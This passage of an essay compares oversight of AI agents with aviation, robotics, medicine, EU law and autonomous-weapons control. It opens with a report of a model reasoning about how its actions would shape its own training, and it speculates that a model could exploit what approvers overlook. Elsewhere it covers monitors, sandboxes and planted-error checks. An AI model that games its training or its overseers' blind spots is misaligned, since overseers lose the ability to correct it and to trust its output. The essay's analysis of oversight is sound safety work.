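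A model may also take its own training into account, which is even less like anything in a cockpit. OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that, during training, sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behavior of future models. In some cases it avoided behavior that training could reinforce, or added warnings with training in mind, and in others it went ahead anyway. None of this shows a model exploiting a careless approver, and some of it looks conscientious. But if a system can reason about what its training rewards, it could in principle also reason about what its approvers overlook. Researchers will find such reasoning much harder to detect if models come to do it without writing it down.

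Developers can weaken the loop without completely understanding the model. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them, and comparing the agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions. They also suggest tracking whether its output becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers show signs of fatigue. A developer that trains on approvals would have to check them against an independent measure of the oversight's quality. For example, it could exclude approvals from reviewers who had just missed a planted error.

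## What happens when one person oversees many fast agents?

Reading an agent's reasoning or comparing its report with a log takes time, and the overseer may have several other agents waiting. An airliner has two pilots for one aircraft, whereas one researcher at OpenAI often has several agents. In October 2026, more than two thirds of the company's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking them would have one minute for every 23 minutes of running time. This measure is crude because an agent can run for a long time and produce very little, but nobody can follow 46 hours of activity in a day the way a crew follows a flight.

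In aviation, an air traffic controller looks after many aircraft at once. But unlike a coding agent, each aircraft has its own crew, who fly it, notice most problems and call the controller when they need something.

### How many machines can one person handle?

In *Fan-out*, the robotics researchers Olsen and Wood give a formula for the number of robots one person can operate at once, which they call fan-out. It depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long each intervention takes.

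Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, also measure how much of a person's attention one robot takes up. A robot that works alone for NT minutes and then needs IT minutes of help takes up IT minutes out of every NT + IT. Dividing the person's whole attention by that share gives the fan-out:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a coding agent can work for 20 minutes before someone has to review its work, and each review takes four minutes. One person can then handle 20/4 + 1 = 6 agents. But six reviews fill the whole 24-minute cycle, which leaves no time to spare for a difficult case.

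Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise drones, and colleagues added the time that machines spend waiting (WT), either because the operator is busy with another machine or because the operator hasn't noticed that this one needs help:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each agent waits six minutes on average, the number of agents one person can oversee drops from six to 20/(4 + 6) + 1 = 3. The formula gives a minute of waiting the same weight as a minute of the operator's time. That makes sense for a drone that burns fuel while it circles. Waiting does almost no harm when a coding agent has finished its task, so its user could reasonably ignore the delay. But if an agent has gone off course and is still working, every minute before someone notices adds to the damage.

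Even the lower number may be too high. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found in *Fan-Out Revisited* that the two most common models overestimate fan-out. They distinguish how long a robot can manage by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. An operator who underestimates the robots checks them too often and handles fewer than the robots' abilities would allow. With AI agents, the opposite mistake seems more worrying. A complacent user leaves each agent alone too long and so appears to handle more of them, while some of the work goes wrong unnoticed.

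The simple formulas also assume that the machines are alike and work independently. Agents changing the same program don't work independently, and if they all run on the same model, one misleading file could cause errors in all of them at once. Mitchell and colleagues point out that teams of agents can also fail because one agent doesn't pass on information that another needs, or doesn't ask for information it needs itself. Someone who reviews each agent separately could easily miss these failures.

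Billings's rule is that an airspace should not hold more traffic than people could handle if the automation stopped. Applied to agents, the rule suggests a stricter limit, which is the number a person could deal with if several failed together. For most people, that is probably well below six.

### How much work does one review cover?

Fan-out depends on the ratio of the time an agent runs alone to the time a person spends reviewing its work, so a more capable agent doesn't necessarily let one person run more of them. Suppose a new model does more work in the same 20 minutes, and reviewing that work takes ten minutes instead of four. The number of agents one person can run falls from six to three, or to two if review takes 20 minutes. Letting the agents run longer helps only if review time grows more slowly than running time. If each agent runs for an hour, one person can run six when review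 takes 12 minutes, but only three when it takes 30.

The amount of work an agent can hand over at once has grown very quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. That horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found it doubling about every 3.6 months.

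So a single review may now have to cover more than three days of a skilled person's work. If checking work takes a tenth as long as doing it, the review has grown from six minutes to 2.7 hours, and an agent that finishes the job in three hours would have a fan-out of about two. The one-tenth figure is a guess, and probably too low for unfamiliar code. The review also has to be careful, because half of the attempts fail at the 50% horizon.

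There are good reasons not to apply the 27-hour figure directly to office work. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

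The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work looks larger still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI. The extrapolation gives a task length of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times the length Naam derives from OpenAI's own tasks, which works out to about 12 minutes. The Rundown AI reports that, in OpenAI's October figures, agents working without anyone stepping in completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

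In work like this, agents need attention sooner, so one person can oversee fewer of them than one might infer from the benchmark. Each review is shorter, but there are more reviews to do, and more of the agents' output is wrong.

### Rare dangers at scale

Fan-out estimates how many machines a person has time for, not how many dangerous actions that person will miss. The expected number missed is the number of actions, times the share that are dangerous, times the share of those the overseer fails to catch.

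Suppose one person's agents take 10,000 actions a week, and one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Both numbers are invented, and real ones would vary enormously with the job. That makes ten dangerous actions a week. The table shows how many of them would be missed at three catch rates. The lowest rate, 13.6%, is what paid testers achieved in Anthropic's experiment with altered permission prompts.

| Share of dangerous actions caught | Missed per week, on average | Chance of missing at least one in a week |
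|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 8.6 | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 1 | 65% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% |

The last column assumes that misses are independent. In practice they probably cluster, because a tired person misses several in a row.

An overseer who catches 90% of dangerous actions is doing very well by the standards of that experiment, but still misses one in an average week. If the same person oversees ten times as many agents, which take 100,000 actions in total, the catch rate has to rise to 99% to keep the misses at one a week. It is much more likely to fall, because spending ten seconds on each of even the original 10,000 actions would take nearly 28 hours, and the testers' catch rate dropped as they worked through more prompts.

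False alarms make overseeing agents less rewarding. If ten of about 10,000 actions a week are dangerous, an overseer who catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones will stop nine dangerous actions and about 100 harmless ones. More than nine in ten refusals will then be mistakes, and a user with work to finish will be tempted to refuse less often.

One way to reduce misses doesn't rely on anyone's vigilance. Halving the number of dangerous actions that agents attempt, for instance by keeping them away from live databases, halves the misses at any catch rate. The harm from each miss also matters, since publishing one password a year could be far worse than deleting one test file a week.

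### How one researcher supervised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, a researcher at Anthropic successfully supervised dozens of agents producing millions of lines of work, though the numbers above make that look hopeless for one person.

Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Mathematicians had long wanted to formalize it, which means writing it in a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, using a language called Lean. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, about one every 32 seconds. A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need five months to read it all.

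Nobody had to check the proofs, because Lean did. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, however confident the summary, and it applies the same standard to the last theorem as to the first.

But Lean alone was not enough. The agents' early attempts failed, which DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) attributes to the agents losing track of which results depended on which and duplicating one another's work. DAPLab, a Columbia University group, built the Prove2Me platform to divide a large theorem into small statements that people or agents can prove in parallel. The platform maps how the statements depend on one another, so an agent can look up which unproved ones are ready to work on. Each statement and its proof sat in a separate file that Lean could check separately, so a mistake in one couldn't spread unnoticed to the others, and the researcher could direct the project without having to remember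 its current state.

The human share of the checking was also small. A person has to confirm that the final statement is Fermat's theorem and that the proof makes no extra assumptions. The theorem fits on one line, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalize it, said that Anthropic's version assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Mistakes along the way did little harm, because if Lean rejected a proof, the agent lost only some computing time and could try again.

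Two months later Anthropic removed the researcher's steering. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, at one-seventh of the original length and without Prove2Me. One agent led and 999 helped, and they claimed tasks and shared notes through a database. Martin calls it a toy experiment, and the agents had a head start, including a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas (minor supporting results) from the first attempt. Still, a fan-out of 1,000 is far larger than any in the robotics research. In the formula, interaction time had shrunk to almost nothing, so the number of agents depended on computing resources rather than anyone's attention. When Anthropic ran the agents on a single shared machine, it reached its limit at about 100 agents.

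Lean checks only the proof. An agent could write a correct proof while also doing something harmful, so Anthropic controlled the agents' conduct separately. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and another monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. The controls could be this tight because proving a theorem, unlike most commercial work, doesn't require access to anything like email, customer records or the live web.

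This way of working leaves out much of what Billings asked for. No person stayed involved throughout or followed what the agents were doing, and nobody could have predicted how they would prove a given lemma. This didn't matter because any valid proof would do. A pilot, however, is responsible for the route as well as the destination, so an unexpected route is a cause for alarm even if it leads to the right place.

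### Which tasks have a mechanical check?

Even the proof checker Lean can be wrong. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a short, bogus proof of the theorem that Lean marked as correct because of a bug, which its developers have since patched. A bug like this could mislead everyone who relies on Lean. Unlike human inattention, though, it can be fixed for all of them with a patch, and they can recheck their old proofs with the new version.

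Mathematics is much harder to supervise without a full formal check. In October 2026, OpenAI released a batch of AI-generated results, many with formal versions. The Rundown AI reports that the next day the company revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

Software falls somewhere in between. A compiler can confirm that a program is well formed, and tests can confirm that it gives the right answer in particular cases. If the task is to make a program faster without changing its output, a computer can measure the speed and compare the outputs, at least for the inputs somebody thought to include. That limitation is how the hidden errors in Dissanayake's experiment got through. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) describes a similar weakness in optimization software, which can consider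 only the variables its designers identified as important.

A mechanical check also makes a task easier to train on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can easily verify an answer, and warned that other kinds of work may not have seen the same speedup. METR's 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents therefore seem to be most capable where they need the least human checking. An employer who sees one person running hundreds of agents on checkable work may wrongly expect the same ratio to work elsewhere.

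Agents now do much of the coding at OpenAI, but the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. No program can settle whether a research question is worth asking, whether an email will offend a customer or whether the owner of some old files still wants them. A person has to read each proposal and think about it, so the number of agents that person can supervise depends on how long this takes.

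## What changes when the overseer is not a trained professional?

The researcher who steered the Fermat proof and the OpenAI staff running several agents at once were experts in the work they had delegated. Many people who use agents lack expertise in the work they delegate, and nobody has taught them to supervise a machine. Airline pilots have years of training, and their colleagues, rules and public bodies help make up for what training can't fix.

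### What surrounds an airline pilot

Six arrangements matter most for supervising automation:

- A license and a type rating. A US airline captain needs 1,500 hours of logged flight time. According to MIT AeroAstro, the university's aeronautics department, the whole path takes about 15 years, including a bachelor's degree and time as a copilot. A type rating is a further qualification for one type of aircraft, so pilots learn its modes and warnings before they have to rely on them.

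- Recurrent simulator sessions. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, give the European requirement as 48 hours every three years. Instructors routinely inject faults, as *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* points out, so that pilots practice diagnosing a problem as well as flying by hand. Good automation seldom fails in service, and most pilots will meet a serious failure only in the simulator.

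- A second pilot trained to challenge the first. Since accidents such as Tenerife, training has given the copilot both the duty and the standing to object.

- Limits on duty time. Regulators cap pilots' working hours and require rest between duties. Tired people are poor judges of their own attention, and a fixed limit doesn't depend on their judgment.

- Confidential incident reporting. Pilots can describe a near miss with little fear of punishment. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so designers and instructors can learn about a confusing mode before it kills anyone.

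- Independent accident investigation. Investigators who work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer look for causes in the machine, the training and the organization. Without them, many inquiries would probably stop at "pilot error".

None of this requires pilots to be naturally more attentive than other people. The airline or the state pays for and enforces most of it, so it doesn't depend on each pilot's good intentions.

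### The user who is also the overseer

Ordinary users usually choose an AI agent because it saves time, but they then have to supervise it. Mitchell and colleagues trace this job to three traditions. The idea that a human in the loop prevents unintended harm comes from aviation, and the idea that a human authorizes serious actions comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In machine learning, the human in the loop gives feedback that developers can use for training. An agent's user may do all three while trying to finish another task.

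Pilots want to arrive on time, but the law requires them to put safety first, and they are on board if anything goes wrong. An agent's user benefits from the time saved, while the harm may fall on somebody else, such as a customer whose data the agent publishes. Because checking the agent's work uses up some of that time, a user who checks very little may be making a choice that is reasonable for themselves but bad for other people.

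Users know what they want, an advantage that a professional license doesn't provide. Yan's participants weren't software professionals, yet they rejected most of the actions that went beyond the user's request. People without training may be quite good at noticing that an agent has bought the wrong thing, but they are likely to be much worse at judging whether a command is dangerous or a contract is sound.

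A very large number of people could become overseers. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* covered the company's announcement in August 2026, and in September OpenAI put the figure at 1.2 billion a week. Most of these people are not supervising agents. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase AI* reported more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and just over 2 million for Codex, the company's coding agent, or about one Codex user for every 450 ChatGPT users. But Codex is only one agent, and its use had already grown fivefold. A chatbot user can also become an overseer just by switching on a feature that lets the chatbot act.

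Duty-time limits would be the easiest of the six arrangements to copy. Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session, so the software could require regular breaks. But users who found this annoying could turn the prompts off or switch to a competitor. Mitchell and colleagues sensibly suggest that organizations rotate their overseers and teach them to recognize fatigue, but this doesn't help someone working alone at home.

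### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act would require some of these arrangements, mostly for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants and AI used as a safety component in certain medical devices. An agent that handles someone's email or shopping would usually fall outside that category.

The current text of the Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely. Most of these requirements resemble Billings's principles for flight-deck automation.

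The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, and explaining the bias to Skitka's students had only a partial effect.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a second pilot, but EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

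According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, the organizations that use high-risk systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. An airline would find these duties familiar but vague. The article sets no number of hours, no examination and no equivalent of a type rating. Its reporting duty falls on the organization, so it doesn't give an employee a confidential way to admit a mistake.

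Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Commission had proposed in November 2025, weakened this duty. Since 27 July 2026, organizations have had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The regulation's stated reason is that a stringent duty didn't suit every organization and burdened smaller firms. The practical change may be small, because guidance on the old wording from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, already stated that employers had no duty to measure what their staff knew.

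The same regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system that was on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. As of December 2026, only the literacy article, the least demanding of the three, applies.

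Most of these rules don't apply to people who use AI at home. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the definition of a deployer still excludes personal, non-professional use. Few people would want a law that fined someone for letting an agent book a bad hotel. But the training duty in Article 4 covers only staff and others acting on an organization's behalf, so nobody is required to train home users either.

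### What medicine could borrow

Doctors fall somewhere between pilots and ordinary users. They have long training and a license, but few of the safeguards that airlines have built around automation. Ong's coauthors include clinicians from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department. In their paper, they argue from experience in both fields and report no new data.

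They think the comparison holds in several respects. Doctors and pilots both work in teams and make high-stakes decisions, often under uncertainty. Medicine has already taken surgical checklists and simulation training from aviation, along with "just culture", in which staff can report errors without retribution. Like pilots, clinicians may lose vigilance and skill when they use a tool that usually works. The paper's evidence on skill comes partly from the colonoscopy study, which critics have given good reasons to doubt.

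The comparison between aviation and healthcare is weaker in other respects. Patients are not standardized the way aircraft of one type are. They also make decisions about their own care, while passengers have no say in how the crew flies. Aviation has central, well-funded safety bodies, but their counterparts in healthcare may be fragmented or short of money.

Ong and colleagues find a further difference in the technology. Pilots may use an automatic landing system only within certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind. A language model can give a confident wrong answer with no sign that it has reached its limits, and the paper leaves open whether engineers can build one that stays within defined boundaries.

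KevinMD's *AI in medicine vs aviation* (2026), an opinion piece, adds that in medicine "the destination itself may be contested". A crew landing in fog knows which runway it wants, but a doctor and a patient may disagree about the goal of treatment. Many requests to agents have a milder form of this problem. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a folder may not know which files they want to keep until the agent has deleted some of them.

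Most of the paper's recommendations concern practice and measurement. Hospitals would set a minimum amount of work for clinicians to do without AI and regularly test how well they perform unaided. Britain's screening program for diabetic eye disease already benchmarks its human graders, but the paper describes this as a rare exception. Trainees would learn to reason independently before they got access to AI, to avoid "never skilling" (failing to acquire a skill at all). Simulations would include AI failures, and staff would face unannounced "surprise breaks" when the AI was unavailable.

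Pilots are taught that when they no longer understand what the automation is doing, they should reduce it step by step, or disconnect it, until they do. A doctor can follow this rule by reading the scan unaided. Someone who can't program but has asked an agent to build an app can't take over the work, and can only stop the agent or ask it to try again. Much of the advice for hospitals assumes that the overseer could do the job alone, which isn't true of many people who use agents.

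### Would training close the gap?

Aviation's record suggests that training works better on some failures than on others. Ong and colleagues describe the loss of manual skill as predictable and reversible if someone actively addresses it. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when the workload is low or the weather is good. Training can also fill a specific gap, such as the Air France 447 crew's lack of practice in flying manually at high altitude, and teach a copilot to speak up.

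Lapses in monitoring have been harder to eliminate. Most of the pilots who struggled in Sarter and Woods's simulator had airline experience on the aircraft type it simulated. According to Ong, the reforms that followed aviation's early automation accidents had been normal practice since the late 1990s. Yet in 2013 the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 misconfigured the autothrottle on the approach to San Francisco and relied on it to maintain their speed. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air, and the crash killed several passengers.

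Training seems to be better at giving people skills and procedures than at keeping them watchful. The evidence is imperfect, because airlines train all their pilots, which leaves no untrained group for comparison. Accident reports also don't record the lapses that training prevented.

A trial with doctors tests more directly whether automation bias persists after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy program worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to receive error-free suggestions and others to receive suggestions containing deliberate, clinically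 significant errors.

The physicians who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that they scored 14 percentage points below the other group's 84.9%. Patel concludes that automation bias isn't an education problem at all, which goes too far. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so it can't show how much worse they would have done without it. Both groups also had access to AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice raising scores rather than bad advice lowering them. The trial does show that physicians remained prone to error after 20 hours of instruction.

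The physicians' twenty hours of training is more than the 16 hours a year that European pilots average in the simulator, but the physicians took a course about AI, while pilots spend much of their simulator time dealing with failures. Training closer to aviation's would involve inserting known errors into people's ordinary work and telling them afterwards what they had missed. Parasuraman's experiments give some reason for optimism, since people kept checking a routine whose reliability varied. Researchers would still need to find out whether the effect lasts with agents and whether users would tolerate the inserted errors.

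The time needed for training is also a problem. Sixteen hours a year for each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users would total about 19 billion hours. Most of them only ask questions and don't need the training, but no employer or regulator can require it even for the minority who run agents.

### What would the course teach?

A pilot's training is based on an aircraft that changes slowly and has a known set of modes, warnings and likely failures. A general-purpose agent has no comparable set to teach, because users can give it any task and its developer may replace the underlying model within months.

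Aviation researchers expect even pilots to have trouble following an AI system's reasoning. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, considers machine-learning assistants that would advise cockpit crews. It argues that no amount of theoretical training would let pilots follow such a system's reasoning unless the system also provided explanations. To address this, the paper lists 165 requirements covering the design of the assistant and the readiness of the organization using it.

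Even users who can't follow an agent's reasoning could learn to back up their files, restrict the agent's access to what it needs, watch for irreversible actions, and compare its report with the log of its actions. An afternoon might be enough to teach these habits. The first two are especially valuable because they limit the damage even when the user has stopped paying attention.

But these habits won't help users find a plausible mistake in a tax return unless they know about tax. Similarly, in Dissanayake's experiment, knowing the programming language seemed to help people more than experience with agents did. A course on agents might therefore teach the wrong subject. This is a problem for training users, because people often turn to agents for jobs they don't know how to do.

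Overseers can be trained to a syllabus when their job is narrow. A hospital that uses one tool to read one kind of scan can collect the tool's mistakes, turn them into practice cases and test its staff on them every year. Nobody can do the same for a person who asks an agent to plan a trip one day and sort out a deceased parent's pension the next.

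## What did the debate on meaningful human control take from aviation?

Armed forces can copy aviation's training more easily than home users can, because their weapon operators are professionals and commanders can order them to train in a simulator. Unsurprisingly, people who want limits on autonomous weapons have borrowed from aviation and from the automation research that developed around it. They did much of this borrowing in the debate on "meaningful human control".

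### How the phrase took hold

In April 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 published a critique of its government's policy on autonomous weapons. The group called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and a legal obligation to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control, according to Fugger's *Borrowing from Airworthiness* (2020). Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, cite a 2001–02 article on robotic warfare that had already used the phrase, but credit Article 36 with making it central to the debate.

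A year later, the phrase was already a major theme when governments held their first talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini think it caught on because people without technical knowledge could understand it and because it was ambiguous enough for governments that disagreed to accept. It also let diplomats ask what people ought to control instead of arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins.

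*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes two views of the purpose of meaningful human control. In the first, it is a principle of weapon design and use that helps armed forces comply with the existing laws of war. In the second, it is a new legal requirement, so a weapon that met every existing rule would still be illegal if nobody had meaningful control over it.

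They also list three worries behind the phrase: that nobody will be accountable when a weapon hits the wrong target, that people will hand moral decisions to machines, and that armed forces will build weapons they can't control. Aviation research has a lot to offer on control, and Billings's argument that responsibility requires authority is relevant to accountability. But aviation has no counterpart to the moral worry, and experiments on pilots can't settle it. Few people would object in principle to an autopilot that lands more safely than a pilot, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini think a decision to kill should belong to a moral agent however well the machine performs.

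### What does control consist of?

Horowitz and Scharre looked at how people use existing weapons and identified three components of meaningful human control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure the attack is lawful; and designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have had proper training.

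These conditions allow for a lot of automation. Horowitz and Scharre think a fighter pilot has meaningful control even when firing at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers to choose the target, and a computer guides the missile. Fugger points out that the three components don't say whether a person must be able to intervene after launch. Scharre later added this requirement, defining effective control as being able to predict the weapon's behavior accurately and to step in if it does something else.

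Article 36 published its own, more demanding list in 2016. As Fugger summarizes it, control is meaningful only if:

- the technology is predictable
- it is reliable, and its performance degrades gradually instead of collapsing
- it is transparent enough for a person to understand its reasoning, goals and limits
- the user has accurate information about the system, the situation and the intended effects
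- a person starts the system at the right time and can intervene in time
- people know that they are accountable for what they do and fail to do

Most of this list resembles what Billings proposed, since he also wanted predictable machines and informed operators who could monitor them. The similarity doesn't show that Article 36 copied him, because anyone who thought about what a person needs to control a machine might write a similar list. The first three items are requirements for the machine, and they are as hard to meet for a weapon that learned its behavior as for a language model.

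Article 36 leaves out two of Billings's corollaries, that the machine should monitor the human and that the operator should have meaningful work throughout the flight. It asks that someone be able to intervene in time but gives that person nothing to do until then, and Bainbridge thought people could not stand by in this way and do it well.

### Can a person veto an attack in time?

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, used research on automation more directly. He proposed five levels of control that look like a short version of Sheridan's ten. Amoroso and Tamburrini give them in slightly modified form:

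1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects the target and attacks, but a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects the target and attacks, following goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Sharkey rejected level 4 as well as level 5. In his version of level 4, the operator has only a limited time to veto the attack. He argued that the time limit reinforces automation bias, because someone who already tends to trust the computer has no time to look for evidence that it is wrong. He used a finding about people from automation research to rule out a kind of weapon.

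The finding also counts against the levels above the veto. Skitka's students and Anthropic's testers mostly went along with the machine's errors, even though nothing could happen until they acted or approved, an arrangement closer to levels 2 and 3 than to a veto. They had much less at stake than a soldier approving a strike, but a soldier may also have less time and worse information.

Level 3 has the clear advantage that a weapon needing approval doesn't attack if the operator is distracted, overloaded or out of contact, while a weapon that only allows a veto does. This protects civilians when the operator fails to respond, but it doesn't help if the operator approves every attack.

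### Different rules for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher, accept Sharkey's levels but doubt that one level can suit every weapon. In their view, human control should act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. They would make levels 1 and 2 the default and allow less control only in exceptions that governments had agreed on.

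| Weapon and use | Minimum human control |
|---|---|
| Default | A person chooses the target |
| Attacks on military targets that people have identified and mapped in advance | A person approves the attack |
| Attacks on targets that appear during a mission, in a structured setting where a person has confirmed there are no civilians | A person approves the attack |
| Defense of an occupied site or vehicle, as with Israel's Iron Dome | A person supervises and can abort |

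They consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control. They also want more human control over weapons that are harder to predict, for instance because they circle while waiting for a target, operate in a swarm or have learned how to make decisions.

The proposal mostly sets conditions on how people may use a machine. The closest parallel in aviation is an operating limit, such as the maximum crosswind for an automatic landing.

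The exception for defensive weapons gives the operator the job that Sharkey thought people would do badly. There are still good reasons for the exception. An incoming rocket leaves little time to act, which is also why nuclear engineers took urgent safety actions away from their operators. The weapon also mostly shoots at rockets and missiles, and it protects a known place. But these limits on targets and location provide most of the safety, so the veto adds less than its place in the table suggests. Crews have failed to stop such weapons from hitting friendly aircraft.

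More human control over a less predictable weapon also helps only if the operator can judge the target independently. An operator who sees only the weapon's classification of a truck, and not the truck itself on a video feed, has no basis for disagreeing. Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore require designers to make weapons interpretable and able to explain their actions in advance. This resembles the accountability Billings wanted from cockpit automation, but it may not be achievable with learned behavior, because a system's explanation may not match the real cause of its choice.

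### What the UN's researchers took from cars and cockpits

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) examines the displays and controls through which people operate such weapons. The study, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which advises governments on weapons issues, draws on a wider range of sources than any of the proposals above. It uses Bainbridge and Parasuraman, research into automated vehicles, and interviews with specialists.

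Some of the lessons Puscas borrows from aviation are about people, chiefly the familiar findings on vigilance and on having to take control suddenly. Puscas reports suggested remedies such as messages that prompt the operator to check the system, or a requirement to search the display for particular objects. Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, told Puscas that the real answer was to give operators meaningful tasks. Billings had reached the same conclusion in 1991.

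Research on cars has found a problem similar to mode error. Drivers are especially likely to crash when a car is between partly and highly automated and they overestimate how much it is doing. Carmakers are developing systems that monitor drivers and, for instance, prompt a young driver to pay more attention. Military researchers have similarly explored using eye movements and other physical signs to estimate an operator's workload. Such methods would provide the monitoring of the human that Article 36's list leaves out.

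Puscas also says that the machine should let operators observe what it is doing, predict what it will do and direct it. Two of these are the requirements that Christoffersen and Woods set for a machine to be a team player. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons similarly required interfaces that trained operators could readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

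A clear display can hide a system's complexity without reducing it. Suppose the screen gives an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target. Puscas asks whether that is high enough to attack, what the other 13% means, and whether the display should present the figure as certainty or uncertainty. The operator may be no better able to decide with the figure than without it.

"Human-centred design" in this study mainly means fitting a system to how people work. A textbook Puscas quotes treats the operator as a component "just like the sensors or underlying code". Billings also wanted machines to suit their operators, but only because the operators were in command. A designer could make a weapon very easy to use without leaving its operator any important decisions.

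The institutional part of the study is about training. A psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory concluded from experience with automated air defenses that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Puscas agrees that training matters but sees two limits to it. Even well-trained people make more errors the longer they supervise, and a weapon that keeps learning after it enters service may behave differently from the system its crew trained on.

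The study doesn't test any of this on weapon crews. Puscas acknowledges that most of the available research covers automation that behaves more predictably than autonomous weapons would, but argues that users often can't see the difference and may face very similar problems. The argument is reasonable for lapses of attention but less convincing for the remedies, which often rely on the machine being predictable.

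### Borrowing airworthiness

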